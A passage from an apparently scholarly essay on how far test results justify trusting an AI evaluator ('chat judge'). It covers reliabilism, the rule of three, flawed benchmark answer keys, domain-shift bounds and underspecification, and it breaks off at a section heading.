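Some tests that the chat judge could pass are more informative than others. Suppose it has to say which of two mathematical proofs is correct, and its answer is compared with the result from a proof checker, a program that verifies every step by fixed rules. Style doesn't affect the checker's results, and the checker wasn't trained on human ratings. If the judge has been choosing the better-written proof, the comparison will reveal this whenever that proof is invalid, so the testers need to include such pairs. Somebody also has to translate each proof into the formal language that the program reads, and a translator who silently repairs a gap would hide a mistake.

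Experimental outcomes are also independent of the judge's taste, but the record they leave can be lopsided. A funder who pays only for projects the judge rated highly will see some of them fail, but she will never learn that a rejected project would have succeeded. She could therefore detect a judge that is too generous but not one that is too harsh, unless she also funds a few rejected proposals, preferably chosen at random.

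Comparing the judge with human raters, who can disagree with it, tests whether it predicts what raters prefer. Whether the comparison also tests the judge's accuracy depends on how often the raters are wrong, and on which cases. Suppose there are 100 pairs of answers, and the correct answer is the more polished one in 80 pairs and the less polished one in the other 20. If the judge and the raters always pick the more polished answer, they will agree on all 100 pairs and be wrong about the same 20.

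There is a simple way to work out how much a comparison of this sort can show. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair is correct. Let $d$ be the share of pairs on which the judge disagrees with the raters, $e$ the share on which the raters are wrong, and $x$ the share on which both of these hold. The judge is wrong when it agrees with mistaken raters or disagrees with correct ones, so

$$\text{judge's error rate} = (e-x)+(d-x) = d+e-2x$$

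Since $x$ can't be negative or larger than either $d$ or $e$, the judge's error rate must lie between $|d-e|$ and $d+e$. In the school mathematics test, the judge disagreed with the experts on 5% of pairs. If the experts were wrong on 1% of pairs, the judge was wrong on between 4% and 6%. If it had disagreed on 5% of pairs with raters who were wrong on 20%, its error rate would have been between 15% and 25%. When nobody knows how often the raters are wrong, the judge's agreement with them puts no useful limit on its error rate.

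Other fields have the same problem. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite a well-known case in which the cost of a patient's care was used to measure how much care the patient needed. Costs may not adequately reflect needs. A system that predicted costs perfectly would have a perfect record by that measure, but its record would not reveal which patients needed expensive care and didn't get it.

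A second language model from the same family as the judge is an even weaker check. Its developers probably trained it on much of the same text and on similar preferences, so it is likely to share many of the judge's mistakes. Disagreement between the two is useful because it shows that at least one is wrong about which answer is correct, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right. Zhang and colleagues' test on open-ended questions could expose an error only if at least two of the three models that supplied the ground truth avoided it. Proposals to rely on agreement among many AI systems face the same difficulty. If the developers asked the judge to mark its own verdicts, they would be in much the same position as Roxanne.

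### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

These checks all compare the judge's verdicts with something outside the judge. Nobody, including its developers, can follow the whole calculation that produces a verdict. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the elements that matter to its result, and essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know them. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, describe two ways a process can be opaque to someone. She may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly, or she may have a record of every step but not enough time to check them. A programmer who understands the hardware can justify each step of a program that prints "hello world", but not of a large climate simulation.

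Durán and Formanek think a researcher can be justified in believing the result of a simulation even though she can't survey its steps, as long as the simulation is a reliable process. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the reliabilism of Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. One of Goldman's examples is a coffee machine. If a reliable machine made today's good espresso, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. Huang and Grote describe a similar attitude in machine learning, where people estimate reliability entirely from performance on test cases and opacity makes no difference to the estimate. This works if there are enough test cases and they come from the same distribution as the cases the model is used on.

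Roxanne's case is awkward for a theory like this because her gauge really was reliable. But Durán and Formanek add a requirement that Goldman's version lacks. A researcher who relies on a procedure to show that her simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons for trusting that procedure. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts by scattering households at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however carefully the researcher checked the rest. The researcher therefore needs a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where it ends.

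Lipton's condition suggests that it is sensible to stop at a check that the process could have failed and that nobody has a particular reason to doubt. This wouldn't satisfy a sceptic, but it would exclude Roxanne, who never made such a check.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability:

- *Verification and validation.* Researchers verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements of the real system.
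- *Robustness analysis.* They build several different models of the same thing and see which results all of them share.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Techniques that worked well in earlier projects tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid the ones that failed.
- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the assumptions and can tell when a result is outside the range they would expect.

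They consider verification and validation the stronger support, and expert knowledge rather weak by itself. To illustrate robustness, they describe two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other moved populations between regions. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The regional simulation put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher, because it assumed that people within a region mix evenly. The agreement on timing is reassuring because the two simulations represented the population very differently. But both used the same starting conditions, so comparing them would not have revealed a mistake in those conditions.

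### More than accuracy

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone is never enough. Its main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time, but strictly it is the chance that the network ranks a random photo from one group above a random photo from the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photos.

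Durán denies that this gives anyone a reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, and calls work of this kind "just a bunch of data analysis". Developers can raise accuracy by choosing the data and adjusting the network's settings. More importantly, what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with existing knowledge of either.

He groups the signs of a reliable algorithm, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types. The technical type covers things such as accuracy, error handling and data collection. The scientific type covers the experts who took part and the established theories they built into the algorithm. The social type includes replication, testing by other groups and open debate about the results. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs, does well on all three.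 It links diseases, genes and drugs in ways that reflect accepted biology, and in 2020 researchers used it to propose an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The team largely accepted this, and laboratory work later supported the original proposal.

Some of these indicators are better evidence than others. The debate about baricitinib was valuable because the critics might have been right about the whole proposal. An expert who calls a result plausible may only be showing that it matches what experts already believed. Durán acknowledges that he has no general method for weighing conflicting indicators, and that his account is too general to identify the right ones for a specific case. A funder could confirm many indicators and still not know how far to trust the chat judge.

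A good record can conceal problems that appear when a system is put to a new use or used in a new place. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk, which was correct according to its data. But doctors wanted to know who would be in danger if everyone received the same care, and the data reflected the different care that patients had received. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home on this advice might remove the treatment that had kept them safe. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

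Durán therefore defines reliability as a propensity, an idea he takes from Alston. A reliable algorithm would give mostly true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet. Reliability in this sense is more useful to the person relying on the algorithm, but it is harder to establish because a track record contains only the cases that did come up.

### Right, but only just

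Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, thinks that even a reliable algorithm may not deserve trust. By trust he means treating the algorithm's output as sufficient for belief, and he argues that people should do this only when they are in a position to know that the output is correct. Knowledge takes more than a true belief from a reliable source. Someone who reads 8:14 off a stopped clock when it happens to be 8:14 has a true belief, and clocks are generally reliable, but she doesn't know the time.

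Vandenburgh's central case is a network that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected patients came from one collection and those of healthy patients from another, and the network learned to tell the collections apart. For example, it used the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. He argues that the network could be right about most patients for the wrong reason.

He makes this precise with a condition on knowledge called safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. Philosophers call the ways things might have gone possible worlds, some nearer to the actual world than others. Let $d(w,w')$ be the distance between the actual world $w$ and another world $w'$. The algorithm's verdict in $w$ is safe if the verdict is also true in every world with $d(w,w')<\epsilon$ in which the algorithm gives that same verdict. The stopped clock's reading is not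 safe because the clock would still have shown 8:14 a minute later.

Researchers can test for safety by constructing the nearby cases. In the X-ray study, they combined healthy lungs with background features from infected patients, and the network did worse on these images. Vandenburgh suggests doing the same with a program that recognises seabirds. If it identifies a gull in front of water, researchers can replace the gull with a warbler and check whether the program still reports a gull.

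An algorithm can meet the safety condition even if it uses an irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that reports whether $x$ is 0 or 1. It calculates $z = x + 0.3xy$ and reports 1 if $z$ is above 0.5. The irrelevant quantity $y$, which is also 0 or 1, affects $z$ but never the answer. Safety also doesn't require an algorithm to withstand every possible trick. A zoo could paint mules to look like zebras, but visitors to ordinary zoos still know that they are seeing zebras, unless painted mules are common in the area.

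A reliabilist can accept most of this and restate it in terms of reliability. Vandenburgh observes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that calls everyone healthy will be right 98% of the time. The reliabilist can answer that this model is wrong about every sick patient, and that the hospital should have measured its reliability on them separately. She can also say that failures in nearby cases lower an algorithm's propensity to be right, which is what Durán means by reliability. And she can ask how similar a case must be to count as nearby. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel in the image differs, but intuitively hardly anything has changed. Vandenburgh agrees that no mathematical measure of distance yet matches these intuitions.

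Vandenburgh's best reply concerns features that go with the right answer nearly everywhere. If gulls are almost always near water and warblers almost never are, the program that looks for water will be reliable over any ordinary range of photographs, even though it isn't responding to the bird. Vandenburgh compares this with a lawsuit over a bus crash in which the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. It would be sensible to bet that the bus belonged to Blue Bus, but a court shouldn't make the company pay on that evidence.

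How much this matters depends on how people use the verdicts. A funder who uses the chat judge to pick 50 proposals out of 1,000 for a closer look mainly cares how many good ones she will miss. An applicant has a legitimate complaint if the judge turned her down because her prose was dull, even if dull proposals are usually worse. Either way, the funder should want the judge tested on proposals whose prose is much better or worse than their ideas. If the judge's success depends on good prose, it will get those proposals wrong, and she can't tell from an overall score whether it depends on prose.

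### The same answers from different workings

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that no track record, however long, could settle what a model is responding to. They discuss scientists who train a network to predict something, use software to find out which features the network relies on, and then conclude that those features play a part in nature. The scientists have checked that the predictions match the outcomes and that the explanation matches the network, but neither check compares how the network works with how the thing it predicts works.

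The X-ray networks also relied on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. Swapping markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Ordinary testing exposed this flaw, because the networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. But suppose that sick patients everywhere also lie differently from healthy ones for the X-ray. A network that relies on posture and one that detects disease would then make identical predictions about every patient anyone could find, so adding more hospitals to the test wouldn't help.

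A sick patient who lies in the same position as healthy people would show whether the network detects the disease or the position. The example assumes that no such patient turns up, so researchers have to edit an image or find a ward that puts everybody in the same position. Oh and Jin stress that both methods require some prior knowledge of the disease or of how the hospital works. The network's record can't provide that knowledge.

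They then imagine a network that is right about every possible input. Even this wouldn't show that it works the way nature does, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. If a scientist bases her account of nature on a perfect network whose workings happen to match nature's, her account is true, but she would have had exactly the same evidence for a false account based on a different perfect network.

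Oh and Jin argue that a scientist who builds known causes into the network from the start, so that it will share nature's structure, has assumed that structure and has not learned it from the network's success. Her assumption also covers only the parts she specified, and the network may carry out each of those parts in a way she did not specify.

The reliabilist can reasonably answer that people who want correct verdicts can rely on a perfect network, one that is right about every case, whether or not it shares anyone's structure. Oh and Jin accept this for prediction and object only when scientists go on to draw conclusions about mechanisms. A funder who only wants to know which proposals are good could therefore ignore their argument, provided that she had a judge that was right about every possible proposal.

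The record she has is on school mathematics, so, like the hospital with the posture problem, she can't tell from it whether the judge follows the reasoning or recognises familiar solutions. To find out, an expert could write a correct solution using a method that no textbook uses, and pair it with a standard-looking solution that contains a mistake. She would need to know what standard solutions look like and work out for herself which of the two was right.

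## How much does a run of successes prove, in the domain tested and beyond it?

The chat judge agreed with the experts on 190 of 200 pairs of mathematics solutions. Even agreement on all 200 wouldn't show that its error rate was zero, because a judge that makes one mistake per thousand cases on average would have about an 82% chance of making none in 200.

### The rule of three

Suppose a judge is wrong on a fraction $p$ of the cases in some domain, and a tester draws $n$ cases from that domain at random. If the results are independent, so that a mistake on one case makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, the probability of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

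$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean tests.

A judge with a 1% error rate has about a 4.9% chance of making no errors in 300 tests. That chance falls to 0.2% at an error rate of 2% and rises to 22% at 0.5%. The clean run is therefore strong evidence against an error rate of 2% but rather weak evidence against 0.5%. The 95% confidence level means that a tester who always calculates bounds this way will set them too low at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this judge's error rate is below 1%, which also depends on how likely the various error rates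 were before the test.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths or even no complications in their series of operations. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above about 10%. The same reasoning works when there are some failures, though the arithmetic is longer. For the chat judge, with ten disagreements in 200, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is a little over 8%.

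*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who try to assume nothing beforehand can get conflicting answers, depending on how they represent their ignorance. After 300 tests without an error, a tester who began by treating every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely should put the chance of a mistake on the next case at 1/302, or 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives 0.17%. The paper recommends using whatever one knows, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". A cautious bound can mislead when someone uses it as an estimate. A funder who did this to compare two judges that had made no errors, one in 30 tests and the other in 300, would put their error rates at 10% and 1%, and might reject the better judge merely because it had been tested less.

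### Dependent cases and chosen cases

The rule of three fails if the tests are not independent. Suppose the 300 tests consist of ten rewordings of each of 30 problems. If the judge always gets all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong, the tester has really run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. Usually the results within a group are related less closely than that. If each group contains $m$ cases and the results within a group have correlation $\rho$, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent tests is

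$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten versions of each problem and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 55, and the bound rises to 5.5%.

The tester also has to draw the cases at random from the range she wants to know about. If she picks problems that she can mark quickly, she learns the error rate only for problems of that kind. Reporting only the best of several judges can also mislead. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a judge's prompt, each on a fresh set of 300 cases, and every version has an error rate of 1%. The probability that at least one version makes no errors is about 63%. If the company reports only that version, its customers will think that a judge with a 1% error rate would rarely do so well.

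A judge may also have seen the test cases before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this problem in a set of 500 programming tasks, which developers had used to compare AI systems since 2024. In each task, a system must fix a fault in a real open-source program, and the programmers' own fix is on the internet. OpenAI gave three companies' models hints about the tasks and found that every model could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. A model that remembers a fix will do better on that task than on an equally hard one it hasn't seen. School mathematics has been on the internet for even longer, so some of the chat judge's 190 successes may have involved problems it had seen.

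### Wrong answer keys

A run with no observed errors is only as reliable as the answers the tester used to mark it. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study reports no side effects, because a study that didn't examine patients' livers, for example, could miss liver damage. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the study looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long, before they apply the rule of three.

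Two audits in 2026 showed how often the answers can be wrong even after experts have checked them. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. The figure rose after human review, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

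The SWE-bench Verified audit found a similar failure of vetting. OpenAI had built the set by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. In the 2026 audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and OpenAI judged that 59.4% of these had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that demanded details the task never mentioned. In one case the test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gave the function another name would fail. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems the model had struggled with, and bad tests are one reason a model struggles. But the flawed problems, about 82 in all, still make up at least 16% of the full set of 500.

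OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, as before. Others checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

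These benchmarks measure systems that solve problems, but a tester could use the same answers as ground truth for a judge. Suppose the answer key is wrong in 15 of 300 cases. A judge that was always right would score 95%, while a judge that scored 100% would have made the same 15 mistakes as the key, perhaps because it had seen the key or shared the blind spots of whoever wrote it. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the second judge's rate of disagreement with the key, but its true error rate could be 5%.

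### Domain-switching

Even with independent cases and a perfect answer key, the rule of three applies only to the domain from which the tester drew the cases. The funder wants to use a judge tested on school mathematics to compare research proposals. Vlerick and Broadbent reject this kind of domain-switching unless the domains have strong logical links.

Their example of folk physics shows why. Someone who believes that a sliding crate stops because its push has run out will never see a crate that proves him wrong, since friction stops every one. But he would also wrongly expect a spacecraft to slow down when its engine is off.

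Vlerick and Broadbent describe two limits on faculties like this. The faculties are narrow in scope, because natural selection adapted them to one environment. The truths they track are also shallow, in that they help people survive but needn't include the underlying laws. Folk biology has the same limits. People can guess well enough how an unfamiliar animal will behave from its resemblance to animals they know, but they tend to explain the resemblance by a hidden essence that every member of a species shares, and evolutionary theory contradicts this.

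A faculty may also succeed in its niche because it skips a step that rarely matters there. People often ignore base rates, or how common something is. Vlerick and Broadbent report the explanation that base rates seldom make much difference in natural environments, so ignoring them saves effort and loses little accuracy. But a doctor interpreting a test for a rare disease needs them. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, only about 2% of the people it flags have the disease, while someone who ignored the base rate would put the figure near 95%.

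### Two hypotheses about the same judge

The difficulty becomes clearer with numbers. Let hypothesis A be that the chat judge is 95% accurate both on school mathematics and on research proposals. Let hypothesis B be that it is 95% accurate on school mathematics but only 60% accurate on proposals, where a coin flip between two proposals would be right half the time. Bayes's theorem gives the effect of any evidence $E$ on the odds between them:

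$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis. For the mathematics test, it is

$$\frac{0.95^{190} \times 0.05^{10}}{0.95^{190} \times 0.05^{10}} = 1$$

The odds don't change, and a million more mathematics problems wouldn't change them, because A and B predict the same result for every one.

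A test on proposals changes the odds between A and B from the first result. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, and ten successes in a row multiply them by $(0.95/0.60)^{10}$, or about 99. A failure divides them by 8, because failure is eight times as likely under B as under A (0.40 against 0.05). Nine successes and one failure would still multiply the odds by almost 8, but eight successes and two failures would slightly favour B.

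Mistakes by the experts who compare the proposals also weaken this evidence. Suppose the experts are wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The judge would then agree with them 77% of the time under A and 56% under B, so ten agreements in a row would multiply the odds of A over B by about 24 instead of 99.

Vlerick and Broadbent go a little too far when they doubt that evidence can ever transfer between domains with no strong connection. The mathematics record can raise the probability that the judge is accurate on proposals by ruling out other hypotheses, even though it doesn't change the odds between A and B. The funder might also consider C, on which the judge is 60% accurate in both domains, and D, on which it is 60% accurate on mathematics and 95% accurate on proposals. The 190 successes out of 200 practically eliminate both. The effect on the judge's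 expected accuracy on proposals depends on how the funder divided her confidence among the four hypotheses before the test.

| Hypothesis | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on proposals | Unrelated abilities: before, after | Linked abilities: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 25%, 50% | 40%, 80% |
| B | 95% | 60% | 25%, 50% | 10%, 20% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 25%, 0% | 40%, 0% |
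| D | 60% | 95% | 25%, 0% | 10%, 0% |

A funder who thinks the two abilities are unrelated starts with a 50% chance that the judge is good at proposals (A or D), and is still at 50% after its successes in mathematics. One who thinks the abilities usually go together also starts at 50%, but ends at 80%. More mathematics problems would not change either estimate. The second funder's odds between A and B would stay at four to one, because they came from her opinion about how the abilities are related, which the mathematics problems did not test.

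### A bound on errors in a new domain

Researchers in machine learning have tried to describe the connection between domains in a way that can be measured. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error of a classifier that moves from a source domain $S$ to a target domain $T$. A classifier here is anything that sorts cases into two groups, such as a judge that marks answers right or wrong. Their setting is one in which people have plenty of right answers from $S$ and few or none from $T$, so $S$ can stand for the tested domain and $T$ for the domain of use. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in a given class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

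$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 \hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_T(h)$ is the error rate in the domain of use, which the funder wants to know, and $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate in the tested domain. An ordinary test estimates $\epsilon_S(h)$, with the uncertainties already described.

The quantity $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the two domains are for classifiers of this class. Any two classifiers disagree with each other at some rate in each domain, and the measure is twice the largest difference between those two rates that any pair produces. Calculating it doesn't require correct answers, because it compares classifiers only with each other. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate a difference like this by training a program to tell which domain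 a case came from. If even a good program can hardly do it, the domains are close.

The square root accounts for the error in estimating that difference from a finite sample. It shrinks as $m'$, the number of unlabelled cases from each domain, grows, and it increases with $d$, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of classifiers is. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 95% confidence, bringing this part of the bound down to 0.1 would take about 60 million cases from each domain.

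$\lambda$ is the lowest sum of error rates in $S$ and $T$ that any single classifier in the class achieves. The proof compares the judge with that classifier, $h^*$, in three steps.

1. In the domain of use, the judge can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the domain of use at most $\frac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ more often than in the tested domain.
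3. In the tested domain, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

These add up to the judge's error in $S$, plus half the difference between the domains, plus $\lambda$, the sum of $h^*$'s errors in the two domains.

One of the two error rates in $\lambda$'s definition comes from the domain of use, and nobody can measure it without right answers from that domain. *A theory of learning from different domains* gives the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then given to a new user. This should work if users generally agree about what is spam. But suppose the new user receives the same kinds of message as everyone else, wants everything they call spam, and considers the rest spam. The filter's error on the old users' email is still 5%, and the difference between the domains is zero, but the filter is wrong 95% of the time for her. Any filter is wrong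 for her whenever it is right for the old users, so $\lambda$ is 1. Her unsorted inbox would look the same if she agreed with everyone else, so someone has to ask her which messages she considers spam.

A further reason not to expect a clever way of estimating $\lambda$ is that finding a large value would amount to finding that the judge fails in the domain of use, despite its low error in the tested domain. Since $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error that any classifier in the class can have, the judge's own combined error must be at least as large, so $\epsilon_T(h) \ge \lambda - \epsilon_S(h)$. If the judge's error in the tested domain is 5% and $\lambda$ is 0.45, the judge is wrong about at least 40% of cases in the domain of use.

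Even if the funder assumes that $\lambda$ is tiny, the bound doesn't help her. Any program could tell a school mathematics solution from a research proposal, and for a flexible class of classifiers this makes half the difference between the domains close to 1, so the upper limit on the judge's error rate is about 100%. The judge may still do well, since the bound covers the worst classifier in the class, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

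### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

Ordinary training can accidentally produce models like the judge in Hypothesis B, which behaves well exactly where people look. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh cases from the training domain. Developers who check only that performance get one of these models by chance or convenience, and the models may behave quite differently outside that domain.

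Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data can reveal only that difference. Suppose infections are growing by 10% a day. This fits $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ as well as it fits $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. With the first pair of values, about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second about 1.5%. A hospital could not work out from the early data which peak to prepare for, however carefully it fitted the model.

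D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Copies that did slightly better on the ordinary test did not reliably do better on the altered images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, a typical pair of copies disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

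The medical examples are closer to a funder's situation. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random seed, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The versions' performance varied more on those images than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, using genetic data mostly from British people. Each predictor used a different selection of genetic markers, drawn from groups of markers that carry nearly the same information. The predictors did about equally well on other British people, but their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people from other backgrounds. The British scores were therefore almost no help in choosing the best predictor for people from other backgrounds.

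D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the training data. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing it, so one skin-cancer model learned to rely on the ink. Every model trained well on those photographs will tend to use the ink, because it improves predictions on them. With underspecification, some of the models may be sound, but the developers can't tell which.

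The funder could use this distinction to run an inexpensive check, if the judge's developers cooperate. The developers could train several judges that differ only in the random seed, confirm that all of them do equally well on mathematics, and run them on the same proposals. If two judges often pick different winners, at least one of them is often wrong, and the mathematics test didn't show which. The funder doesn't need to know which proposals are best to run this check. But agreement wouldn't show that the judges are right, because they may all be relying on the ink.

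### Reasons to expect A

The mathematics record can't favour A over B, so any preference for A needs another justification. Sometimes that is easy to find. A test that ran from Monday to Friday can't refute the hypothesis that the judge is 95% accurate on weekdays and 60% accurate on Sundays, but we can dismiss that hypothesis because nothing in the judge's operation depends on the day of the week. It is much less obvious whether a proposal differs from a mathematics solution in a way that affects the judge.

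One possible reason is that the two tasks use the same skill. Ben-David and colleagues expect many language tools to work on new types of document because grammar, for example, depends on general properties of the language and changes little from newspapers to novels. Noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow may be similar, so a judge that can do it in algebra might also do it in a proposal whose experiment couldn't support its claim. But this is only part of assessing research. Suppose that in 30% of the comparisons the worse proposal has a gap in its logic, and that in the other 70% the proposals differ in something else, such as whether the equipment is sensitive enough. If the judge is 95% accurate on the first group and guesses on the second, its overall accuracy is $0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.5$, or 63.5%. The funder would then have a judge much like the one in hypothesis B, even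 though the skill transferred perfectly.

Simplicity is a weaker reason to prefer A to B than it seems. A describes the judge's results more simply, because it has one accuracy for both domains and B has two. But the results come from some process inside the judge, and the simplest process that fits them may be more accurate in one domain than in the other. For example, preferring whichever solution looks more like a textbook is easier than following the argument, and it would probably do well on school mathematics and badly on new research.

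The best reason to trust something outside the range where it was tested is knowledge of how it works. Someone who has tested a mercury thermometer only between 0 and 30 degrees Celsius can sensibly trust it at −20, because she knows that mercury keeps contracting steadily as it cools. She also knows not to trust it at −50, because mercury freezes at about −39. Her tests alone would not have justified either belief. Similarly, when different values in their model fit the early infections equally well, epidemiologists can choose between them by studying patients to learn how long people stay infectious, and by estimating transmission from data on how people mix. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how the chat judge reaches its verdicts. Measurements of how similar evaluators have done in new domains could partly make up for this, although they would come from other evaluators and other domains.

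Two people may therefore reasonably disagree about A. Suppose A and B are the only possibilities. One funder relies on the judge's origin, which suggested a probability of roughly 27% that it is reliable on proposals. Another is more impressed by its general reasoning ability and puts that probability at 80%. Experts whose answers both funders trust then compare ten random pairs of proposals. If the judge gets all ten right, the first funder should move to about 97% and the second to 99.7%. If it gets only six right, both should fall below 2%. Testing the judge on another thousand mathematics problems instead would leave them at 27% and 80%.

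## How do learned evaluators perform outside the domain they were trained on?

A funder who can't test the chat judge on proposals can at least look at how other evaluators performed on tasks they weren't trained for. Researchers have measured this in earnest since about 2023. In a typical study, they take an evaluator trained on one kind of material, show it pairs of answers from another kind, and count how often it picks the answer they have independent reason to think is better, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

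### The first measurements

In 2023 the usual evaluator was a fine-tuned language model that gave its verdict without written reasons. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained such models to pick the better answer on one kind of task and tested them on another. They covered 69 of these shifts and made the 15 hardest into a benchmark called GENIES. The models tended to prefer answers that resembled ordinary internet text, instead of learning to prefer whichever answer followed the instruction.

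Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether a model can learn to be more accurate than its teacher. They trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves, and measured how much of the performance gap the strong model recovered. For example, the strong model recovers half the gap if its teacher scores 60%, it scores 70% when trained on the teacher's labels, and it would score 80% when trained on correct labels. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model could perform at about the level of GPT-3.5. On predicting which chat answers people prefer, as a reward model does, the strong models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

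Results were more encouraging when evaluators were applied to harder problems than those they were trained on. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained reward models on the easier problems in a set of competition mathematics and used them to choose among candidate solutions to the harder ones. The reward models were useful for this, although they were trained without labels for the harder problems. However, this shift is within mathematics, and the harder problems use many of the same steps as the easier ones.

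### From RewardBench to JudgeBench

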